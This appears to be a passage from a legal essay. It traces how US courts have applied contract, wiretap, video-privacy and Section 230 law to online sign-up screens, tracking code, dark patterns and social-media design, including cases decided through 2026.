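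The Ninth Circuit ruled on browsewrap twelve years later. Kevin Nguyen had tried to buy two HP tablets from Barnes & Noble, which cancelled the order because demand was too high, according to a case summary from Willamette University (2014). A conspicuous link to the terms appeared throughout the bookseller's site. Hunton & Williams' *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Enforce Browsewrap Terms* (2014) reports the court's holding that the link did not give customers enough notice.

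Three later rulings dealt with designs between these extremes. In Meyer v. Uber (2017), the Second Circuit enforced terms linked from an uncluttered registration screen that said "By creating an Uber account, you agree". In Sellers v. JustAnswer (2021), a California appeal court refused to enforce terms against people who had signed up for a cheap trial, because it thought they were unlikely to search the page for small print linking to 26 pages of conditions. In Berman v. Freedom Financial Network (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a notice in tiny grey type that read "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions", on a page where the button was labelled "This is correct, Continue!"

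*Berman* set out the test that the Ninth Circuit still uses for sign-in wraps. The company has to prove two things:

1. The website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. Judges consider the size, colour and position of the text and whatever competes with it for attention. They also consider the transaction, since someone opening an account has more reason to expect terms than someone making a single purchase.
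2. The user did something that unambiguously showed agreement. A click counts only if the site explicitly stated that this click would mean accepting the terms.

The judges in *Berman* said the company could easily have met the second requirement by adding the words "By clicking the Continue button, you agree". Over the next two years the Ninth Circuit enforced sign-in terms used by Ticketmaster and by a shop for runners.

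### ClassPass's three screens

In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla bought a subscription from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. She paid $39 for the first month, after which the price would rise to $79. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed California's gyms, then resumed charging her a little over a year later. She sued under the state's automatic renewal and consumer protection statutes, and ClassPass asked for arbitration. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 in her favor.

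The first page she saw did not mention any further terms. Each of the next three had a sentence about them in small grey type, with the links in blue.

| Screen | Sentence | Button she clicked | Majority's objection | Judge Bybee's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, asking for an email address | "By clicking 'Sign up with Facebook' or 'Continue,' I agree to" the terms | "Continue" | The sentence was below the Facebook button, where someone using email had no reason to look | It was in the same box, centimetres from both buttons |
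| 2, asking for a name | "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use" | "Continue" | No button was labelled "sign up", so the act that meant agreement was unclear | The wording could have been clearer, but the law does not require a perfect match |
| 3, asking for card details | "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" | "Redeem now" | Nothing connected the click with the terms, and a nearby line about gift cards confused matters | Anyone who had just entered her card details knew she was signing up |

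Screen 1 had adequate wording but was poorly positioned, while the other two were better positioned but had inadequate wording. The judges refused ClassPass's request to consider all three together, writing that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". They also found the transaction ambiguous because the site offered a "membership" but promised "no commitments". This ambiguity did not help ClassPass, which had the burden of proof.

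Bybee thought the majority had ignored the court's precedents. The running shop had won in 2024 with a notice that began "By submitting your order" and a button marked "Place Order", which do not match exactly either. He predicted that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results" and that companies would switch to clickwrap. That might be good policy, he wrote, but the judges were "neither the Congress nor the California State Assembly". His colleagues had tightened the rules for companies by reading precedents closely, without a new statute. Supporters of judge-made law say courts should be able to do this. Bybee objected that companies had designed their screens around the earlier readings.

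ClassPass asked the full court to reconsider on 14 April 2025, according to Crowell's *ClassPass' Petition for Rehearing Will Tell the Future of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025). Judges in the circuit were still applying the decision in August 2026.

### JustAnswer's changing payment page

The day after that petition, the same court, the Ninth Circuit, decided *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025). JustAnswer sells answers from experts, and its customers alleged that paying between $1 and $5 for a first answer had enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The company had redesigned its payment page several times, so the court had to judge the version each customer saw separately.

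Tasha Davis saw a small grey notice on a grey background, away from the button. Kristie Nelson saw a version with more legible colours, but the text was still small and away from the button. Three others saw a pre-ticked box beside a sentence beginning "I agree", and then clicked "Connect now". The page had no explanation that connecting meant accepting the terms, so these customers had not agreed either. The judges suggested that the result might have been different if the customers had ticked the box themselves.

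The court denied that it had created a checklist for designers. That is accurate for the first requirement, for which the judges recommended "a hefty dose of common sense". For the second, they came close to prescribing a formula, because they assumed an adequate notice would usually contain a clause starting "By clicking".

Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the opinion and a separate one criticising the precedents it followed. In ordinary contract law, he wrote, a person agrees by acting in a way that the other side can reasonably take as agreement, and paper contracts need no special wording. He also thought the court's remarks about links could "freeze the internet in judicial amber". The court had said in *Berman* that underlining alone would often fail to show that text was a link, but Nelson thought any reasonable user would recognise an underlined link.

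### Did tiny differences decide the next cases?

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has followed these cases on his blog. The Ninth Circuit decided three of them within ten days in August 2025, and *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2025) treats them as evidence that Bybee was right. Those three rulings and three later ones appear below.

| Case | Design | Did the terms bind the user? |
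|---|---|---|
| Morrison v. Yippee, Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | "By clicking below, you agree", directly above "Start subscription" | Yes |
| Plata v. Lands' End, Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | The link to the terms did not work | No |
| Massel v. SuccessfulMatch, Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | A box that users had to tick, with links in the same colour as the text | Yes |
| Blackburn v. ClassPass, trial court, April 2026 | Three sign-in screens from 2019 and 2023 | Yes |
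| Skaggs v. X.ai, trial court, August 2026 | Notice at the bottom of a black screen, below a line for existing users | No |
| Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | A purchase page and several trial forms | Only on one form, for one of two plaintiffs |

In 2024, a trial judge refused to enforce the terms of Yippee, a video subscription service, although Goldman (2024), in *Another "Sign-in-Wrap" TOS Formation Process Fails*, thought most lawyers would have expected the judge to enforce them. After the reversal, Goldman invited readers to explain why Yippee's screen passed when ClassPass's and JustAnswer's had failed. One possible explanation is that Yippee's notice identified the click that meant agreement and was right above the button, while none of the failed screens had both features.

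The second ClassPass case is harder to explain. Blackburn, who had joined in 2019, only months before Chabolla, was suing over credits she could not redeem. The notice about terms was below the Facebook button on the sign-up screen, as it had been for Chabolla, but Judge Orrick thought a reasonable user would see it. He distinguished the earlier case partly because Blackburn had created an account through Facebook, and partly because her screen was headed "Sign up". Goldman, in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, compares the state of the law to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He points out that the notice referred to signing up with Facebook while the button said "Continue with Facebook", and that the ruling does not cite *Godun*.

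Orrick had a better ground for distinguishing the cases. Blackburn's 2019 checkout page included the words "By clicking the Redeem now button, I agree", which would have fixed the defect in the third of Chabolla's screens. But Orrick did not say which of Blackburn's three screens had formed the contract, so companies cannot tell how much that wording mattered.

In the X.ai case, a user alleged that the chatbot Grok had disclosed his private information, and the company wanted to move the case to Texas under its terms. The judge thought that someone who opens an account and discusses his health and finances should expect terms to apply, but she found the notice of them too hard to see. She reasoned that a new user would stop reading at the line just above it, "Already have an account? Sign in", according to Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*. The notice's white links also hardly stood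 out from the light grey text around them.

The Ninth Circuit's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), issued on 31 August, is a memorandum, a short ruling that does not bind later courts. SimpliSafe sells home alarms. On its purchase page, a wide white space separated the grey notice from the "Place order" button. A warning that the company would save the customer's card details was more prominent, in larger, italic, navy blue type. On two forms for a trial of its monitoring service, customers agreed to terms "by submitting this number", but the button was labelled "Next". The judges thought customers might believe they were not submitting the number until they finished signing up.

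Only one of the two plaintiffs had seen another form, which both sides agreed created a contract. The court therefore sent all his claims to arbitration, while the other man's claims stayed in court.

Bybee's prediction was right about the first requirement. Judges looking at the same screenshots have repeatedly disagreed about what a reasonable person would notice, and the Ninth Circuit reversed the trial judges in both the Yippee and Massel cases. The second requirement has been more predictable. A company can usually satisfy it by copying the button's label into its notice, though trial judges sometimes overlook a mismatch. In October 2025, one upheld the terms of the weight-loss app Noom even though the notice referred to "proceeding" and the button said "continue". Goldman (2025), in *The Wrap Taxonomy Vexes the Judge in the LinkedIn Insight Tag Cases*, expected the decision to be reversed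 if the user appealed.

Companies can also avoid the uncertainty by using clickwrap, which asks customers to tick a separate box to accept the terms. The Ninth Circuit called clickwrap "the safest choice" in the Ticketmaster case, two years before ClassPass lost. Companies that keep a sign-in wrap save customers one click at the checkout but accept a less certain contract. Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, doubts that the extra click would lose ClassPass many customers.

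Badly drafted terms can be unenforceable even when users tick a box to accept them. Goldman also reports that in August 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Virginia, refused to enforce an arbitration clause that tenants had accepted this way on a rent-payment site. The company had reserved the right to change the terms at any time without notice, so under Maryland law its own promise to arbitrate was worthless.

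### Other courts, other answers

The Second Circuit, New York's federal appeals court, has interpreted the same principles more favourably to companies. In *Najah Edmundson v. Klarna Inc* (2023), a shopper used Klarna, which lets people pay in four instalments, to buy something from GameStop. Klarna's automatic deductions overdrew her account, and her bank charged her $70. She sued Klarna for fraud and under Connecticut's consumer protection statute, alleging that it had concealed this risk.

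Klarna's last screen had the sentence "I agree to the payment terms" directly above a button marked "Confirm and continue". This resembles ClassPass's third screen and lacks the explanation that the Ninth Circuit requires. The trial judge refused to enforce the terms for that reason, but the Second Circuit reversed her. It said a click counts as agreement if a reasonable person would understand it that way, and that it had never required companies to tell users so explicitly. The screen was uncluttered, and a shopper who still owed three payments would expect terms to govern them.

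Both courts say the states' rules on forming a contract are materially the same, so differences in state law do not explain the two approaches. In *Godun*, Nelson thought the Second Circuit was right and the Ninth Circuit should follow it. He also worried that the Ninth Circuit's rule was spreading to California's state courts. Federal judges are supposed to apply state contract law in these cases, but they decide so many that state judges had begun to cite the federal test.

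The Second Circuit's approach still has limits. In Sudakow v. CleanChoice Energy, the company mailed a customer an arbitration clause weeks after she signed up. The court held that she did not accept it by continuing to pay for electricity, according to Business Law Today's *Four Recent Second Circuit Decisions Make Arbitration Just Another Contract*.

Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares two appeals rulings from elsewhere that year, one for the consumer and one for the company. The Eleventh Circuit refused to bind a subscriber to the video service Zeus. The notice began "By subscribing", but it was in small grey type below two large red buttons, among text about age limits and renewals. The Sixth Circuit enforced terms against a man who had clicked "Calculate" and then "Calculate your FREE results" on a mortgage site. It called the question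 of visibility "close", but relied on the blue link just below the button and a second notice on the next screen. The rulings can be reconciled, as Proskauer thinks, because the screens differed, but a designer would have struggled to predict both results.

A third case shows how a company can make up for a flawed consent screen. Users of Cleo AI, a money-management app, had signed up on a 2019 screen that did not say what would count as agreement. While their lawsuit was under way, two of them clicked "I agree" on an update to the terms. In May 2026 a Pennsylvania judge held that the new arbitration clause covered their existing dispute and put their claims on hold. The third plaintiff's claim continued because he had not seen the update. Cleo has appealed.

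### How well the courts kept up

Courts did follow the designs, but slowly. They now apply principles first written for parking tickets and warehouse receipts to download buttons, phone apps and a chatbot's sign-up page, and no legislature had to update those principles. The Second Circuit ruled in Specht's case against Netscape in 2002, but the Ninth Circuit did not reject browsewrap until 2014 or set out its full test for sign-in wraps until 2022. In 2023, 21 years after its Netscape decision, the Second Circuit still described online contract formation as "a subject of recent development".

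*Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a survey of California cases, found that no standard of notice predominated and that courts generally deferred to sellers. It suggested that the Ninth Circuit's recent approach might bring more consistency. Goldman's impression is that judges have become much stricter since early 2025. Both may be right, because the survey's cases go back well before *Chabolla*.

These rulings decide where a dispute will be heard, and seldom whether anyone was deceived. Five years after buying her subscription, Chabolla had won only the right to argue in court that ClassPass's charges were unlawful. The JustAnswer ruling did not decide whether turning a $5 question into a $46 monthly fee was deceptive. If either company had used a proper tick box, the same complaints would have gone to an arbitrator, however misleading the price display was. Contract law therefore gives companies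 much more reason to make the words "I agree" clear than to make the price clear.

The law on consent and the law on deception have also come to overlap. According to Nelson, the California court in *Sellers* took its standard of notice partly from the state's automatic renewal statute, which requires "clear and conspicuous" disclosure of renewal terms. He objected that whether a contract exists is a separate question from whether a seller broke that statute. If he is right about the source, part of the judge-made rule on hidden terms came from a legislature.

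### Defining a dark pattern in a statute

Judges have also had little evidence about how people use these screens. Goldman notes that the second ClassPass ruling cited no research for several findings about what reasonable users would understand. In one relevant study, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults a doubtful identity-protection plan. About 11 per cent accepted it on a plain screen, and about 26 per cent did so under mild pressure, such as a "recommended" label on the option to accept. An aggressive version with several extra screens persuaded about 42 per cent, but it also annoyed people. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has reason to prefer the mild designs, which a court is also less likely to call fraud.

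California's consumer privacy statute, which voters amended in November 2020, defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent to the use of personal data, and neither does accepting general terms of use that mix data practices with unrelated matters. The statute therefore does not recognize, for personal data, a kind of agreement that contract law accepts whenever the link to the terms is visible enough.

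Dickinson's objection to defining such designs in advance applies here. The definition is vague about where persuasion starts to impair autonomy and broad enough to cover a truthful but pushy screen. The statute does not require an intent to deceive, and the state's regulations treat intent as only one factor.

The regulations reduce the vagueness with examples. A cookie banner that offers "Accept All" and "More Information" fails because refusing takes more steps than accepting. That example is clearer guidance for companies than "the user's natural flow", the phrase the Ninth Circuit used when it rejected ClassPass's first screen. The definition's breadth is less worrying than it looks, because it applies only to privacy choices under the statute and would not have helped Chabolla with her gym charges.

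The statute also lets a regulator act before any customer sues. In March 2025 California's privacy agency announced that Honda would pay $632,500 over several alleged violations. One involved a cookie tool that required two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them all. Honda settled, so no judge had to decide whether the extra step impaired users' autonomy.

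## Two statutes tied to their time: California's wiretap law and Section 230

California's privacy statute let a regulator act against Honda, but it lets individuals sue only over data breaches. People who object to online tracking therefore often sue under an older law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which the legislature passed in 1967 to combat wiretapping. Judges have to decide whether words written for telegraph and telephone lines cover tracking code and chatbots.

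Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, is rigid for a different reason. Its words still fit the internet fairly well, but it displaced the judge-made rules on who is liable for what people post online. Courts took 25 years to find many claims that it did not bar.

### A wiretap law for websites

CIPA makes it a crime to tap a telephone line, or to read a message without everyone's consent "while the same is in transit". Victims can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their losses, whichever is greater. A website that tracked 10,000 Californians could therefore owe $50 million, even if none of them had lost any money.

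Most of these websites install another company's software to record visits, target advertisements or run a chat window, and do not intercept anything themselves. Since nobody can eavesdrop on their own conversation, plaintiffs argue that the software supplier is the eavesdropper and that the website helped it.

In Javier v. Assurance IQ (2022), a man asked for a life insurance quote on a website. Software from a second company, ActiveProspect, recorded everything he typed and clicked. He reached a screen asking him to accept a privacy policy only after he had answered the questions. The Ninth Circuit held that this was too late, because CIPA requires consent before the recording starts. It also remarked that the section applies to the internet "though written in terms of wiretapping". The ruling was only a memorandum, but hundreds of similar suits followed it.

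### Is the software a tape recorder or a listener?

The next dispute was whether a software supplier counts as an outsider to the conversation. California's courts had already decided two relevant telephone cases. In 1975 a court held that a person who tapes his own call does not violate this section. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court held that a lawyer might have violated it by listening on an extension while a client talked to her husband.

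In 2021 a federal judge compared recording software to the tape recorder, because the supplier only provided a tool and kept the data for the website. When Javier's case returned to the trial court in 2023, Judge Charles Breyer disagreed. He held that a supplier is more like the lawyer on the extension if it is capable of using the recordings for its own purposes, whether or not it does. A separate clause of CIPA prohibits using intercepted information, so he saw no reason to require use under this one. He still dismissed the claim because Javier had sued too late.

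Ambriz v. Google (2025) applied Breyer's test to artificial intelligence. People who called companies such as Verizon spoke to a virtual agent that Google supplied. When a human took over, Google's software kept monitoring the call, transcribed it and suggested replies. Google said it could train its models on the calls only with its client's permission. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because a contractual restriction did not make Google technically incapable of using the data.

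These judges were interpreting a statute, but they reasoned much as Denning had about the telex, by comparing a machine with two precedents it resembled. Unlike Denning, they could not change the category if neither comparison worked well, because the legislature had fixed it.

### Two-tenths of a second

Courts have had more trouble with the words "in transit." In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had to apply them to a company that treats eating disorders. From 2019 to 2024, its website contained the Meta Pixel, code that reports visitors' actions to Meta, the owner of Facebook. The company meanwhile told visitors on the site that communications were "100% confidential" and that it would never share their personal information.

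Jane Doe, who had been diagnosed with anorexia in 2021, visited the site in June 2022. Facebook began showing her ads for the company and other mental health services the same day. Chhabria accepted that the web addresses Doe had visited were the "contents" of a communication because they revealed that she had looked up anorexia and explored treatment.

Meta received the data about 0.2 seconds after her browser sent it to the website. The data was encrypted and split into packets, so Meta had to reassemble it before doing anything with it. By then her message had already reached the website. Meta filtered out some sensitive web addresses before storing the rest, but Chhabria compared this to sorting mail without reading it, and he ruled for the company.

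Other judges had held that capturing a message as the user sends it is enough. Chhabria admitted that courts, "including probably this one", had been "all over the map". He also admitted that the result was strange, because Meta does the same thing to the visitor whether it receives the data just before or just after the website does.

Doe had a better argument based on the words "attempts to learn". If Meta captured her message in order to learn its contents later, the attempt arguably began while the message was on its way. Chhabria found this reading plausible but rejected it for two reasons. Another section of CIPA already prohibits recording confidential communications, and the broad reading would make that section largely redundant. CIPA is also a criminal statute, and courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, even in a civil suit.

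The second reason shows that a statute's penalties can affect its ability to adapt. The FTC Act's remedies were weak, but CIPA carries prison terms and $5,000 awards. These penalties give lawyers a strong incentive to invoke CIPA against every new technique, and judges a reason to refuse to apply it.

A statute's wording also affects how easily courts can apply it to new technology. New York's 1903 statute, like CIPA, carried a criminal penalty, yet Oetken could apply it to cloned voices. CIPA's second clause is harder to extend because it depends on when someone reads a message. That made sense when an eavesdropper had to listen as the words went down the wire, but it has little to do with what Doe complained about.

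General law did not help Doe either. Chhabria had already dismissed her claim under the state's unfair competition statute because she had not lost any money. He said he would also rule against her on a medical privacy statute and on unjust enrichment, a common-law claim. A regulator might have done better. In 2023 the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had shared health information with Facebook and others after promising to keep it private. The FTC obtained $7.8 million without having to establish when anyone had read the data.

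### A law that nobody has rewritten

Chhabria called CIPA's language "a total mess" and wrote that the legislature should probably "erase the board entirely" and start again. He noted that legislators had amended the section in 1988, 1992, 2011 and 2022 to address matters such as police interception, prison terms and telephone companies, but had never adapted it to the internet.

One attempt had already stalled. In June 2025 the state Senate unanimously passed SB 690, a bill to exempt tracking for a "commercial business purpose" from the wiretap law, after removing a clause that would have applied the exemption to pending lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill, and the Assembly put it off until 2026. Critics fairly objected that nearly all the tracking people sue over has a commercial purpose.

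Those who want to keep CIPA can point to its opening section, which refers to "the development of new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping. The legislators of 1967 expected eavesdroppers to find new methods, though they could not have imagined the Meta Pixel. The law has also helped people in ways that newer statutes have not. In August 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Meta had violated the section on recording, which does not contain the words "in transit", by collecting data from the period-tracking app Flo.

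The conflicting rulings leave companies unsure whether a common piece of software is lawful, which is a serious problem for them. But *Javier* suggests that companies are fairly safe if they ask visitors for consent before the software starts recording. Companies that do not want to ask face the most uncertainty.

### The law on videotapes reaches the Supreme Court

Justice Elena Kagan made a similar point about another old privacy statute in October 2026. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988, after a reporter obtained a list of 146 films that Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. The Act prohibits a "video tape service provider" from disclosing what its customers watch. Mark (2026) explains in *Does a video store privacy law apply online?* that a customer can claim $2,500.

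The drafters added "or similar audio visual materials" to their description of videotapes, and in 2012 a federal judge relied on that phrase to allow a claim against the streaming service Hulu. Congress also updated the Act that year, in what EPIC's *SCOTUS to Hear Case Over Proper Scope* (2026) calls the "Netflix Amendment". The update made it easier for customers to consent online but did not change the definition of a consumer.

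That definition is the issue in Salazar v. Paramount Global. Michael Salazar subscribed to an email newsletter from 247Sports.com, a website Paramount owned, and watched videos there while logged into Facebook. He alleges that Paramount sent his viewing history to Meta through the Pixel. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court to Clarify Meaning of “Consumer” Under VPPA*, the Act covers anyone who is a "subscriber of goods or services" from a video provider. Salazar argues that a newsletter counts as a service. The Sixth Circuit held that the subscription must be for video, but the Second and Seventh Circuits had read the phrase more broadly.

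The Supreme Court heard the case on 14 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Kunzelman (2026), in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*, reports that Kagan found the statute's language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could ask for consent or stop selling people's information. The lawyer replied that some companies would put everything behind a paywall. Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many trial judges had dismissed similar claims. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought most justices favoured Salazar.

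If Salazar wins, the Act will cover a website's newsletter readers because its drafters chose the general phrase "goods or services". But however the Court rules, the Act will protect a list of the videos someone watched but not a list of the articles they read. Judges cannot remove that difference, which exists because Congress was responding to the reporter's visit to a video store in 1987.

### CompuServe, Prodigy and the penalty for moderating

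Before 1996, courts had begun to decide when an online service was liable for its users' defamatory statements, starting from the rules for print. A newspaper is liable for a libel it publishes, even in a reader's letter, because its editors choose what to print. A bookshop or newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel, since it cannot read everything it sells.

In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), the online service CompuServe carried a daily newsletter called *Rumorville*, which an outside firm wrote and uploaded. A rival alleged that *Rumorville* had called its business a "start-up scam". Peter Leisure, a federal trial judge in New York, found that CompuServe had no more control over the newsletter than a library or newsstand has over its stock. He ruled for CompuServe because it had no reason to know about the statements.

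*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) reached the opposite result. In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud in a share offering. The firm sued for $200 million. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service, used software to screen out offensive words, and appointed volunteers to enforce its guidelines. Justice Stuart Ain, a state trial judge, distinguished *Cubby* on these facts. He held that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by choosing to control what users posted.

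Both judges applied the old categories competently, but together their rulings discouraged services from removing abuse. A service that removed nothing could expect the lenient rule for newsstands, while one that tried to remove abuse could be liable for whatever it missed. Prodigy's users were posting about 60,000 messages a day, far more than its staff could read. Ain anticipated this objection and answered that customers would pay more for a supervised service, compensating the service for its greater legal risk.

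The ruling looked worse after Daniel Porush, who had been the brokerage's president and had sued alongside it, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999.

### Congress replaces the case law

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden introduced the bill that became Section 230 of the Communications Act about five weeks after Ain's ruling. It became law on 8 February 1996, less than nine months after the ruling. Under its central provision, nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law but does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. In their report, the negotiators named the Prodigy decision as one that Congress wanted to overrule.

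Congress did not say what should happen to the rule for newsstands, so the courts had to decide in Kenneth Zeran's case. On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack, and told buyers to call Zeran's number in Seattle and ask for "Ken". Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement, complained to AOL. AOL removed it, but new ones appeared, and by the end of the month he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes.

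Zeran sued AOL for responding too slowly. His lawyers argued that Congress had protected services only from a publisher's liability, so AOL could still be liable as a distributor that knew about a libel. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument. Chief Judge Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that distributors are a kind of publisher, and that keeping a message online after a complaint is still a publisher's decision. He also feared that if complaints created liability, services would delete any message that drew a complaint.

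So judges displaced more of the common law than the statute's words required. Congress meant to reverse the Prodigy ruling, but judges used the same provision to abolish the rule in *Cubby*, which might have let Zeran win. Other courts followed *Zeran*, sometimes reluctantly. California's Supreme Court did so in 2006 while acknowledging "some troubling consequences", and it told people who disliked the result to ask Congress to change the law.

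### Would the courts have corrected themselves?

A New York case gives some idea of what would have happened without the statute. An impostor had opened Prodigy accounts in the name of Alexander Lunney, a teenage Boy Scout, and used them to send a threatening email and post vulgar messages. In December 1999 New York's Court of Appeals, the court that had rejected Abigail Roberson's claim, ruled for Prodigy under the common law, without relying on Section 230. It compared email to a telephone call, for which the telephone company is not responsible. It also held that Prodigy had not published the bulletin board messages, even though the company reserved the right to remove some kinds of language.

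New York's judges removed most of the perverse incentive themselves, four and a half years after Ain's ruling. Congress had done so for every state in less than nine months. A company operating nationally in 1996 could not have known when New York's highest court would rule, or whether courts elsewhere would agree. The best argument for Section 230 is that it gave services a clear answer while the industry was still small, and let a website with few lawyers end most suits over its users' posts with a motion to dismiss.

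This certainty hurt people like Zeran. Section 230 stopped courts from developing the common law on this question when they had barely begun. Otherwise, they could have kept the lenient rule for services that knew nothing and developed a stricter one for those that ignored repeated warnings. They might also have specified how quickly a service had to respond and how much proof a complaint needed.

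Zeran's case supports Bennett Moses's point about who lobbies before an injury occurs. His trouble began two months before Cox and Wyden introduced their bill, but he was only one man, busy with phone calls. Most of the people the Act would later leave without a claim did not know it, and some had not been born. Her point has limits, because the House approved the proposal by 420 votes to 4, and many members wanted to get services to remove more pornography, not just to save them money. Victims can also organise later. In 2018, after a campaign that included families of sex-trafficking victims, Congress created an exception for websites that facilitate sex trafficking.

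### Suing over the design of the product

Section 230 bars claims that treat a service as the publisher of someone else's information. Lawyers eventually tried to avoid it by treating the service as a manufacturer, arguing that an app maker, like a car maker, must take reasonable care to design a safe product.

The argument failed at first. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on Grindr, a dating app for gay men, and sent about 1,100 strangers to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that Grindr was defective because it had no effective way to block an impostor. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that his claim depended on what the impostor had posted, so Section 230 barred it, as it had barred Zeran's.

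It succeeded in Lemmon v. Snap (2021), where the facts allowed a cleaner separation. A Snapchat filter displayed the user's speed on a photograph or video, and many young users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. In May 2017 three young men in Wisconsin drove at up to 123 miles an hour, ran off the road and died. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Two of the families alleged that Snap knew about earlier accidents and had negligently designed the app to encourage speeding.

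The Ninth Circuit let the families sue because their claim did not treat Snap as the publisher of another person's words. Snap had made the filter itself, and the filter would have been just as dangerous if nobody had posted the resulting picture. Snap removed it a few weeks after the ruling.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died in 2021 after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. Although strangers had made the videos, the Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. It relied on a Supreme Court ruling from eight weeks earlier that treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as expression under the First Amendment. Judge Paul Matey would also have abandoned *Zeran* and let Nylah's mother sue TikTok for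 knowingly distributing the videos.

Other appeals courts have disagreed about recommendations. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, held that Section 230 protected Facebook from a claim about its algorithm by the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. The court reasoned that deciding what to show people is what publishers do.

### The social-media trials of 2026

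Plaintiffs then extended the design theory from single features to whole services. Thousands of plaintiffs, including young people, school districts and states, sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube, alleging that the companies had designed their apps to be addictive. A state judge in Los Angeles took charge of one large group of cases, and a federal judge in Oakland took another.

In November 2023 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about poor parental controls, weak age checks, the difficulty of deleting an account, and filters that alter a user's face. She held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds, the failure to block use during school hours, and algorithms that promoted addictive use, because fixing these would change how the companies published other people's posts. A month earlier the Los Angeles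 judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had refused to apply product liability law to the apps but allowed ordinary negligence claims to proceed.

The first juries ruled against the companies, but most of the later cases ended in settlements.

| Date in 2026 | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico against Meta | Jury verdict for the state |
| 25 March | K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, against Meta and Google, Los Angeles | Jury verdict of $6 million |
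| July | Second Los Angeles test case | TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled; the plaintiff dropped her claim against Meta |
| 26 August | States against Meta, Oakland | Settlement in the second week of trial |
| September | Alabama against TikTok | Settlement of at least $100 million |
| October and November | Two teenagers against all four companies, Los Angeles | All four settled |

After the verdict for K.G.M., Meta asked the judge to set it aside, arguing that she had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. This is the hardest argument for the design theory to answer, because an endless feed needs content to hold a user's attention, while the speed filter in *Lemmon* was dangerous without any posts. K.G.M.'s side can reply that the same posts would have held her attention for less time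 if the feed had stopped. The judge refused Meta's request in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta and Google both appealed in July.

Meta also tried to stop the federal cases before trial. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit held that it could not yet hear the appeal, because Section 230 provides a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that about 2,400 suits could therefore continue, with the main question about the statute undecided. The ruling also makes Section 230's protection less certain, because if a trial judge rejects the defence, a company may have to pay for a full trial before an appeals court considers it.

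The states' trial began in Oakland the following week. Meta settled eight days after the planned start, while the head of Instagram was testifying. It agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It also agreed to put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours, strengthen age checks and limit "like" counts. Some of these changes closely resemble the ones that Gonzalez Rogers said in 2023 that private plaintiffs could not demand. The states obtained them by agreement, so no court had to decide whether Section 230 allowed a judge to order them.

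In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) asked Dickinson why companies were settling cases they might win. Dickinson thought the companies had decent defences, especially that it is hard to prove a particular feature caused a person's injury, but that they did not trust juries to accept them.

In August, Meta also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada decision that let the state's attorney general pursue similar claims, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). Meta relies on the First Amendment as well as Section 230. If it wins on the First Amendment, Congress could not restore the claims by amending the statute. K.G.M.'s case was still on appeal in November, more than five years after *Lemmon*, and the appeals courts had not yet agreed on how to distinguish publishing from product design.

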